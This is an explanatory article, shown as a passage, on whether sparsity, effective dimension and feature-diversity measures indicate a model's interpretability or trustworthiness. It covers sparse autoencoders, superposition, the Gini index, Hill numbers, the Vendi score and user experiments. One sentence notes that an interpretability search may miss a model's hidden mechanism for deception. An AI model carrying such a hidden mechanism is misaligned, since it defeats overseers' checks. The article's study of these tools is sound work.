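# Sparsity, Effective Dimension and Feature Diversity as Measures of a Model's Trustworthiness

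## What are these numbers supposed to measure?

Researchers usually compare machine-learning models by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right. Some also report numbers that describe the inside of the model. Sparsity measures how few features, weights or internal units a model uses. A feature is a property of the input that a model uses or represents; in a simple model it is an input variable, such as a person's age. Effective dimension counts the directions that a layer's internal activity fills, giving more weight to directions that carry more of the activity. Feature diversity measures how much a set of features differ from one another instead of repeating the same information. These researchers offer the numbers as signs that people can understand the model, and sometimes as signs that people can rely on it.

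Counting a model's features might help in choosing between two models of about equal accuracy. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again, for use in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a simple linear predictor with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137. A replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reported 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for its own simple statistical model. Accuracy gives a court little reason to choose one such model over the other, but the court could prefer a two-feature rule because anyone can work through it with pencil and paper, and a defendant can check whether both entries are right.

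Even here the count needs care, because COMPAS collects 137 features but may not give weight to all of them. The count also doesn't address the best-known complaint about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Neither the accuracy figure nor the feature count shows this disparity, and a two-feature rule might have it too.

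### Trustworthiness and interpretability

Trustworthiness is the degree to which a model deserves to be relied on. It consists of separate properties, and a model can have some without the others. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, lists seven: safety; fairness; privacy protection; validity and reliability; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; and explainability and interpretability. The 2023 text treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Interpretability is half of one entry on this list, so even a perfect measure of it would leave most of the list unmeasured.

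Other frameworks list different characteristics of trustworthiness. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five of these frameworks. One of them, the language-model test suite DecodingTrust, has eight characteristics, including toxicity, privacy and fairness, but not explainability or transparency. Steinle also shows that which model ranks as most trustworthy can depend on how the characteristics are weighted. In DecodingTrust's results for eight older models, GPT-4 ranked first when robustness had the most weight, and Llama-2 ranked first when all the characteristics had equal weight.

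Interpretability is how well a person can understand and predict what a model does and why, for a stated purpose. (NIST splits this in two, with "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means to a user.) The purpose matters because a model can serve one and fail another. Someone may want to predict the model's outputs, to find its errors, or to explain the mechanism behind them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, turn two of these purposes into measurements:

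- Explanation utility is the rate at which people correctly predict a model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the rate without one.
- Debugging utility is the same difference for the rate at which people fix the model's errors.

An explanation of a mechanism is harder to score, because it can fit every observation and still be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One unit becomes active before the model writes a masculine word in Spanish. The unit could represent "doctor" or "male", and both readings fit all the training data, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

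### From the number to understanding, and from understanding to reliance

A proxy is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. Counting a model's features is quick, but finding out whether people understand the model takes an experiment, and finding out whether it deserves reliance may take years of use. The count can serve as a proxy for trustworthiness only if people can understand models with low counts and can trust models they can understand.

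Writers often make both claims together. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on models that detect objects in images, describes a sparsity score for heat maps, which show which pixels mattered to a decision. The score is the highest value in the map divided by the average. A high score means that the map concentrates on few pixels, which is supposed to make the explanation clearer and so affect the user's understanding of the model and trust in it. Trust in this sense is the user's attitude, and it can be high even when the model does not deserve it.

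The argument that a low count makes a model easier to understand starts from the limits of attention. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven things at once, plus or minus two. A model with five terms fits within that limit, but one with 137 does not. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives the standard medical version, in which a penalty during fitting pushes most of a survival model's coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a doctor only a few to follow.

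Sparsity does not guarantee that the reader knows what the few remaining items mean. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) offers a thought experiment about a beam described by an equation with just two terms. Without prior knowledge that ties each term to a physical mechanism, nobody learns from the equation why the beam behaves as it does. The paper concludes that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for interpretability. An earlier paper, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), tested sparsity in attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each position in a text. Concentrating the weights on fewer positions did not lead to a small set of influential words, and may have made the weights a worse guide to the model's decisions. Counting the features in a whole model may also measure the wrong thing.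 *Sparse and Faithful Explanations* argues that people often care about how few factors explain one decision, and that this number is already low in most common types of model, however many features the whole model has.

The best argument for basing reliance on understanding is that a model can do well on a test for bad reasons. Lee and colleagues point out that two models may give identical answers while one reasons soundly and the other uses a shortcut that will fail on new inputs. Someone who can see inside the models has a chance of telling them apart before the shortcut fails. NIST adds that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, and that it is hard to establish whether an opaque system is secure or fair. Steinle reports that some researchers go further. Many different models often reach nearly the best possible accuracy on a task, and these researchers would trust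 the most interpretable of them when the stakes are high.

But a visible fault remains until somebody looks for it, recognises it and repairs it, and the argument assumes that all of this happens. NIST itself acknowledges that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Steinle objects that the stronger view ignores the other components of trustworthiness, some of which may suffer because attackers can exploit explanations to copy a model or extract private data. Steinle also objects that this view gives no guidance where an opaque model is much more accurate than any readable one. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as "largely untested".

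### Sparsity in an official catalogue

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists sparsity as a metric in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry gives two reasons. The first is that a few highly important regions indicate a good explanation better than several mildly relevant ones. The second is that a model with more zero weights or inactive units needs less computation, memory and storage, which reduces its energy use and carbon footprint. The entry also mentions robustness.

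The sparsity of a heat map and the sparsity of a model's weights are different quantities. A model with no zero weights can produce a sparse heat map, and a model with 95% of its weights at zero can produce a blurred one. The energy argument for sparsity is more direct than the interpretability argument, because fewer operations use less electricity whether or not anyone understands the model.

A metric's listing in the catalogue is weak evidence that it works. Anyone can submit a metric, and the OECD also collected some automatically from a database of research papers and used ChatGPT to fill in fields such as the principle a metric serves. The OECD's secretariat checks submissions for accuracy, but the site carries a disclaimer that the listed metrics are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organisation or its members.

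### Neurons, features and latents

The features of a linear predictor are its inputs, which are easy to count, but in a neural network someone first has to find the features. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activity on a given input is a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron doesn't always stand for one feature.

A toy layer shows how this can come about. Suppose that it has two neurons and must keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it concerns law, and whether it concerns cooking. Two neurons give two numbers, so the layer's activity is a point on a plane. The model can still fit in three features by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

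- French: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now has the same value for an English legal text as for an English recipe, and neither neuron matches a single feature. This is superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. It works only if the features seldom occur together. A French text about the law of cooking, which has all three features, would put the layer at (0, 0), the same point as a text with none of them.

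The idea that large language models work this way is still a hypothesis. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several features, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE that may or may not match a real feature. In the toy case three latents are enough, and the legal text becomes (0, 1, 0): no French, one unit of law, no cooking. The trouble is that (1, 2, 1) gives the same point, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Accurate reconstruction is no reason to prefer either. The standard training objective therefore has a second term:

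‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z

Here h is the layer's activity, ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it, z the latents' values (none below zero), and λ the strength of the penalty. The values sum to 1 for (0, 1, 0) and to 4 for (1, 2, 1), so training favours the first. This is a better argument for sparsity than the appeal to short attention spans, because without the penalty there is no single decomposition to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the latents mix features if the penalty is too weak and lose information if it is too strong.

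In the same example, only one latent is active on the legal text, so the L0 (the number of non-zero entries) is 1 for that input. This is different from how often the law latent fires across a whole collection of texts, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that people sometimes conflate the two. The layer's effective dimension can never exceed 2, although the layer holds three features.

Researchers mostly rely on two scores to judge whether latents mean anything. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict which texts activate a latent, given a written description of it such as "legal language". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a variant in which the judge sees four texts on which a unit fires and one intruder from another unit, and must pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed one time in five. Sparse probing starts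 with a known concept instead. The researcher labels texts as legal or not, and tests whether one latent, or a few, can be used to tell them apart.

Neither score shows whether the latents differ from one another. An SAE with three copies of the law latent and none for French or cooking would score well on descriptions, since each copy's description would be true. Diversity is therefore measured separately. *Weights Read and Write Features* gives a similar reason, that the interpretability score could be high even if every component meant the same thing.

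All these scores measure the SAE, which is a stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search an SAE for signs of deception and find none, they have learned that the SAE has no latent for deception, but the model may still have a mechanism for it.

### Four tests of a measurement

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for properties like personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty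 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The same concern applies to sparsity and effective dimension, although they are not benchmarks, because "interpretable" is at least as contested as the terms in that review.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) borrows a scheme from social science that separates a broad background concept, a precise version of that concept, an instrument, and the resulting measurements. For the recidivism predictor, the background concept might be "understandable", the precise version "a defendant can work out the score unaided", the instrument a count of input variables, and the measurement 2. The scheme helps to locate the weak point in papers that report sparsity, which often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without stating a precise version.

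Four tests help show whether such a number measures what its name claims. The simplest is repeatability. SAE training begins from random values, so researchers can train twice on the same activity and check how many latents in one run have a match in the other. Passing this test proves little by itself, since a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms also gives the same reading every time. Failing it is more informative, because a latent that disappears on retraining is a poor candidate for a part of the model.

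Agreement with known truth is harder to test, because nobody knows the true features of a real network. Researchers therefore build artificial data whose true features they know. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses 100,000 samples built from 1,000 known features, and measures how many of those features a method recovers. The drawback is that the artificial data have whatever structure the researchers assumed.

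A good measure should also distinguish real features from random directions. If latents found in a trained model score well, random directions should score badly under the same procedure, because they contain nothing the model learned. This is one form of discriminant evidence, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as a measure's failure to correlate with things unrelated to its target.

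The last test is whether the number predicts an outcome that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score but miss the real question. For a feature count, the right outcome depends on the claim. If the claim is that people can understand the model, the outcome is how well they predict or correct it. Their trust in the model is not a substitute, and sparsity predicts even that poorly, according to *Clarity* (2026). If the claim is that the model deserves reliance, the outcome must be one of the properties on NIST's list, such as the error rates for Black and white defendants that ProPublica compared, and somebody must measure it without using the count.

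## How are sparsity, effective dimension and feature diversity calculated?

"95% sparse" means little until somebody says what contains the zeros. At least five things in or around a model can be sparse:

- input coefficients, when a linear model multiplies most of its inputs by zero and so uses only a few of them;
- weights, the numbers by which units in a neural network multiply the signals they receive;
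- activations, when most neurons or latents are inactive on any one input;
- circuits, when most features have no connection to most other features (a circuit is the part of a network that researchers believe carries out one task, described as nodes and connections);
- explanations, such as a heat map that concentrates on a few pixels.

A model can be sparse in one of these ways and dense in another. Suppose two neighbouring layers each have 1,000 latents, about 10 of which are active on a typical text. The activations are sparse, but every latent in one layer may still affect every latent in the next, so a full diagram of the connections could have a million arrows. Similarly, a network with 99% of its weights at zero can have every neuron active on every text. Zero weights remove connections, so weight sparsity brings circuit sparsity with it if the neurons are the features. But if the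 features are overlapping directions, each spread over many neurons, a few remaining weights can still connect many features.

Averages can also hide how activity is spread across latents. If 10 of 1,000 latents are active on the average text, the average latent is active on 1% of texts. This is true whether every latent fires on 1% of texts or ten latents fire on every text and the other 990 never fire.

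### L0, the Gini index and kurtosis

The list (0, 1, 3, 5) has three non-zero entries, so its L0 is 3, whether the entries are coefficients, weights or latent values. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that a tiny entry adds as much to this count as a huge one, which makes L0 useless on noisy data, where almost nothing is exactly zero. Counting only entries above some threshold helps, but then the answer depends on the threshold. (Conventions differ too. Their table of formulas counts the zeros, so that a higher number means sparser, while their text counts the non-zeros.)

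L0 is also hard to use in training. A slight change to an entry usually leaves the count the same, so the count doesn't indicate which way to adjust the entry. The SAE objective therefore penalizes L1, the sum of the latents' values, which is an imperfect substitute. Both (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) have an L1 of 9, although the second is more evenly spread, and halving every value halves L1 without changing the pattern.

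The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally people share wealth. With the N entries sorted from the smallest, c₍₁₎, to the largest, c₍N₎, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) × (N − k + ½) / N

It is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N when one entry has everything. Kurtosis measures how peaked a distribution is, and Hurley and Rickard use the version

κ = Σc⁴ / (Σc²)²

which is 1/N for equal entries and 1 when a single entry has everything. The ordinary kurtosis of statistics textbooks first subtracts the mean and also multiplies by N, so values from the two versions are not comparable.

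Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them taken from work on wealth inequality:

- Robin Hood: moving some value from a large entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity.
- Cloning: joining the list to an identical copy of itself changes nothing.
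- Bill Gates: making one entry richer and richer raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding zeros raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index met all six rules. L0, in the form that counts zeros, met Scaling and Babies. Kurtosis met Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates, but it can break the Robin Hood rule. Changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the list slightly more equal, so kurtosis should fall, but it rises from 0.656 to 0.659. In a test on lists of zeros and ones, kurtosis hardly changed until nearly all the entries were zero.

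These results favour the Gini index for measuring how unequal a list is, but they matter less for measuring how much a person has to read. Under the Cloning rule, an SAE with twice as many active latents in the same pattern gets the same Gini index, although a person who wants to understand its output has to read twice as many descriptions. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning arguable for some uses.

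### Counting by shares

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a wood where 97 trees out of 100 are oaks and the other three are each something else. Four species are present, but the wood is nearly all oak. Their solution is to turn the amounts into shares p that add up to 1, and to calculate

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

These are the Hill numbers, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses to connect several measures that look unrelated. With q = 0 the formula counts the non-zero shares. As q approaches 1 it becomes exp(−Σ p log p), the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. With q = 2 it becomes 1/Σp², the participation ratio. All three give n when there are n equal shares, but they differ when the shares are unequal because small shares count for less as q rises.

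L0 and the entropy-based count can rank two codes (the values of the active latents on one text) in opposite orders. The code (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L0 of 4. Its values sum to 10.3, so the shares are about 0.971 for the first value and 0.0097 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares is 0.164, and the entropy-based count is exp(0.164), or about 1.18. The code (1, 1) has shares of one half each and scores 2 on both measures, so it is sparser by L0 but less sparse by the entropy-based count. It is also less sparse by kurtosis (0.5 against 0.999) and by Gini (0.5 against 0.72), if it is written as (1, 1, 0, 0) for the Gini calculation so that both codes have four places.

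Either ranking can be right. The value 1.18 describes the code better if the three small values are noise, but it is misleading if each of them can change a later decision, because a person then has four latents to understand.

### Effective dimension

To calculate effective dimension, researchers record a layer's activity on many inputs and measure how much it varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how every pair of neurons varies together. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would match the overall pattern of variation. This number need not be whole.

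Suppose that the variances v are 4, 2, 1 and 1. A simple count of the non-zero ones, the rank, is 4. The participation ratio is

(Σv)² / Σv² = 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22 ≈ 2.9

The entropy-based count is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. For shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.213, so the count is about 3.4. All three are Hill numbers of the same shares.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the participation ratio became popular because very small directions barely change it. A fifth direction with a variance of 0.001 would raise the rank from 4 to 5 but change the participation ratio by less than 0.001. The entropy-based count reacts to small directions more than the participation ratio does but less than the rank, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*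 (2026) notes. The measures differ more when there are many small directions. With one variance of 90 and ten of 1, the participation ratio is 1.2, the entropy-based count is 1.7 and the rank is 11.

The entropy-based count is usually called effective rank. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced it for signal processing, where engineers wanted a smooth version of rank that a computer could minimise. It is calculated from the singular values of a matrix, so the result depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which give an effective rank of 3.4 in the example. The singular values of the activity table, after the averages are subtracted, are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, which are 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. These give an effective rank of about 3.8. Researchers who report an effective rank should therefore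 say which matrix they used.

Ridge effective dimension replaces the fixed formula with an adjustable one:

d = Σ v / (v + r)

A direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension if its variance is far above the constant r, and nearly 0 if it is far below. For the variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, r = 0.2 gives about 3.5 and r = 1 gives about 2.5. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) applies the formula to a matrix of feature directions and keeps r between 0.1% and 10% of the average eigenvalue, which would be 0.002 to 0.2 for the variances above. If r stays fixed, the result also depends on units. Doubling all the activity multiplies each variance by four, which raises the dimension from 2.5 to 3.4 when r = 1 but does not change the participation ratio or the effective rank.

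Mean dimension, a different quantity, is the average size of the groups of inputs that interact to produce an output (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022, *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*). For independent inputs that average zero, x₁ + x₂ has a mean dimension of 1, because each input acts alone, and x₁ × x₂ has a mean dimension of 2. Mean dimension describes how the output depends on the inputs, not the activity inside a layer.

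### What the variances leave out

Rescaling one neuron can change the participation ratio without changing the model's outputs. For example, two independent neurons that each have a variance of 1 have a participation ratio of 2. Multiplying the first neuron's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the variances become 100 and 1, and the participation ratio drops to 1.02.

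One remedy is to standardise each neuron to a variance of 1 before the calculation, which amounts to using correlations instead of covariances. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) standardises survey answers from people and from two language models in this way, because the three sources differed in how widely their answers varied overall. But standardising makes a neuron that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot. It also makes the result depend on how the main directions of variation line up with the neurons. With variances of 100 and 1 along two directions, the correlation-based participation ratio is 2 if each neuron matches one direction, and 1.02 if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. The covariance-based ratio is 1.02 in both cases.

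Directions that are rarely active add almost nothing to the participation ratio or the effective rank. For example, suppose three directions have a variance of 1 each, and the activity along a fourth is 1 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The fourth direction's variance is about 0.001. The participation ratio is 3.002 and the effective rank is 3.008, so both round to three. If the fourth direction responds only to requests for help with a crime, a safety team would care about it more than about the other three.

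The amount of data matters as well. Chun and colleagues show that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the measured participation ratio follows

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons in the recording. With a true value of 100 and 1,000 neurons, 200 texts would give about 62 and 2,000 texts about 87. The error arises because the ordinary formula multiplies some entries of the table by themselves. Chun and colleagues correct most of it by averaging only over products from different inputs and different neurons. Noise, by contrast, pushes the number up, since it adds a little variance in every direction. To remove noise, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits the data into two halves and keeps only the variation that the halves share.

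Variances don't describe the shape of the data, even when they are known exactly. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2. But their intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them, is 1, because the angle alone locates each point. Del Giudice shows the opposite case, an elongated ellipsoid that extends in all three dimensions but has an effective dimension of exactly 2. Effective dimension can therefore be higher or lower than intrinsic dimension and is not an approximation of it.

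Many researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of curved shapes from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in about four times as many, and in a solid about eight times. In d dimensions the factor is about 2 to the power d, so they can estimate d from how fast the number of neighbours grows. This works even if the shape curves, as long as it is nearly flat close up. The TwoNN method needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

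Neighbour methods don't measure how much of the total variance each direction carries, so they count both a long thin strip and a square as two-dimensional. Chun and colleagues say that TwoNN's estimate stays stable as the sample grows but is often very sensitive to noise. At very short distances, noise can scatter the points of a thin curve in every direction, making the curve look like a solid.

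### How much of a dimension one feature gets

Variance-based counts cannot exceed the number of neurons, but under superposition the number of features can. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore ask what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. They train small networks that squeeze many known features through a few neurons and rebuild them on the other side. In these networks each feature i has a known direction Wᵢ, and its feature dimensionality is

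Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The numerator is how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including i itself, extends along that direction.

If two features share one neuron by pointing in opposite directions, +1 and −1, each has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and a feature that the network has not learned scores 0. In the toy layer for French, law and cooking, the law and cooking directions each extend −0.5 along the French direction, so French scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Law and cooking also score two thirds, so the three scores add up to 2, the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that the scores generally add up to the number of neurons when a network packs its features efficiently.

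In their trained networks, the scores clustered at particular fractions. Besides one half and two thirds, these included three quarters, where four features form a tetrahedron, and two fifths, where five form a pentagon. They suspected that this neat pattern was at least partly specific to the toy model.

The formula does not include how often features occur together, so two opposed features score one half each however often they appear in the same text. It also requires the features' true directions, which nobody knows for a real language model. Its value can jump when a feature's direction shrinks to zero, so Tajfar and Tajfar add a constant to the denominator.

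The participation ratio can also count features when it is applied to the lengths of the feature directions, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) does in the same kind of toy model. If k features have directions of equal length and the others have length zero, the result is k, so for French, law and cooking it is 3. For the layer's activity on texts that each have exactly one of the three features, equally often, the participation ratio is 2, so "the participation ratio of the layer" could mean either number.

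### The effective number of features

Bereska and colleagues estimate how many features a real layer holds by applying the entropy-based count to an SAE's latents:

1. Run many texts through the model and record the value z of every latent at every position.
2. Add up each latent's values over the whole collection.
3. Divide each latent's total by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ.
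4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
5. Take the exponential, F = exp(H). This is the effective number of features.
6. Divide by the number of neurons, N. A ratio F/N above 1 is their sign of superposition.

If the latents for French, law and cooking have totals of 50, 25 and 25, F is about 2.8. With two neurons, F/N is about 1.4. If the three totals were equal, F would be 3 and F/N would be 1.5.

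F always lies between 1 and the number of latents in the dictionary, and it can be far below the number in use. Bereska and colleagues describe a network with 1,000 interpretable features but an F of only 50, because most of the features are rarely active. They also report a real example from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with layers 512 neurons wide, in which 21,000 latents were active at some point. They give F for that layer as 5,600 in the text but 10,000 in the caption to their graph, so F/N is about 11 or about 20, depending on which figure is right.

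Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The formula alone doesn't justify this interpretation, because it uses how active the latents are but not their directions. Three equally active latents would have the same F whether they pointed the same way or at right angles to each other. Bereska and colleagues note that the interpretation also assumes that each latent matches one real feature, that a latent's size reflects its importance, and that the latents carry independent information. They recommend using F to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count.

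### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure of feature diversity is the number of latents that are active on at least one text. This number rises with the size of the text collection, because larger collections activate more of the rare latents. It also counts duplicate latents separately.

Average similarity measures duplication among latents directly. Each latent has a direction in the SAE's decoder, the part that rebuilds the layer's activity, and the measure is the average cosine between these directions over all pairs of latents. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. (A decoder-similarity measure can also help in choosing L0.) In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) criticise averages of this kind for growing less sensitive as diversity increases. For example, suppose a collection consists of equal-sized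 groups of identical items, with nothing in common between groups. Each doubling of the number of groups lowers the average similarity by less, from 1/2 for two groups to 1/4 for four and 1/8 for eight, if each item's match with itself is counted.

Their alternative is another effective number. The steps are to choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, to fill an n × n table K with the similarities between all pairs, and to find the eigenvalues e of K/n, which add up to 1. The Vendi score is

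VS = exp(−Σ e log e)

The Vendi Score is 1 if all n items are identical and n if they have nothing in common. It rises from 2 to 4 to 8 in the example of the groups. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places it in a family of measures that mostly estimate an effective number of distinct items. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other Hill numbers, so users can choose how much weight to give rare kinds of item.

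Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score for collections such as generated images or molecules. For latents, the score depends heavily on the choice of similarity function. With cosines between directions, French, law and cooking score 2, because three directions in a plane span only two dimensions. Two opposed features score 1, as if they were the same feature. The cosine version can never exceed the number of neurons, which is also the upper limit for effective dimension. A similarity based on how much the latents overlap in the texts that activate them doesn't have this limit, and three latents that never fire on the same text would score 3.

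### What happens when one feature splits

Suppose an SAE has four latents, for law, French, cooking and sport, whose directions are at right angles. Each has a quarter of the total activation, and each text activates only one of them. A larger SAE, trained on the same layer of the same model, replaces the law latent with four near-copies, perhaps for contracts, crime, tax and property, and the cosine between any two of them is 0.95. Each legal text activates one of the four, and each of the four has a quarter of the old law latent's activation.

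| Measure | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ever active | 4 | 7 |
| L0 (latents active on one text) | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of features, F | 4 | 5.7 |
| Average cosine between different latents | 0 | 0.27 |
| Vendi score, all latents weighted equally | 4 | 3.6 |
| Vendi score, latents weighted by activation | 4 | 4.2 |

The participation ratio of the model's activity stays the same because the model has not changed. The number of latents and F both rise, and a reader could take either as a sign of a richer set of features. Average similarity also rises, which suggests less variety. The equally weighted Vendi score falls because four of the seven latents now concern law. The activation-weighted score rises by only 0.2. Friedman and Dieng prove that this version stays the same when a feature splits into perfect copies that share its old weight, so the increase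 comes entirely from the small differences between the four directions.

L0 stays at 1 because only one of the four near-copies fires on each legal text. If all four fired on every legal text, each at a quarter of the old strength, L0 would be 4 on those texts and F would still be 5.7.

The split may reflect a real difference in how the model treats contracts and crime, in which case the larger SAE has found something that the smaller one missed. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether an SAE is discovering features or creating them. In one of their tests on a small network, F stopped growing as the dictionary got larger, as long as the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing at every size they tried, which they attribute to splitting.

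## Do people understand a model better when it uses fewer features?

People predict a model's output more accurately when the model uses few features and they can see how it combines them. Experiments provide much weaker evidence that people also make better decisions with such a model or notice more of its mistakes.

### Pricing apartments with two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Linear models multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

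The researchers randomly divided the first experiment's 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same prices for nearly all the apartments. Differences among the four groups with a model therefore came from how the model looked.

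Participants who had a model practiced on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual sale price. The table gives the averages that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021. The first three columns of figures cover ten ordinary apartments, and the last covers an unusual one with three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet.

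| Model | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error in own estimate | Own estimate for the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
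| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

The two-feature model with visible weights was clearly the easiest to predict. Its weights were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which people can remember. Participants who saw eight weights predicted the model less well than those who couldn't see the weights.

The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than they were. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured weight of advice instead, which is 0 for someone who ignores the model's price, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it and 1 for someone who adopts it. Again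 the two versions did not differ significantly. In the first experiment people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on that confidence. This difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

The models overpriced unusual apartments because they added $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the home. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than participants who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no strong effect of the number of features on these corrections, but users of the smaller model gave higher estimates on average than users of the eight-feature model, which suggests they corrected the error less. This was true whether the weights were visible or hidden, and it happened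 again in the second experiment.

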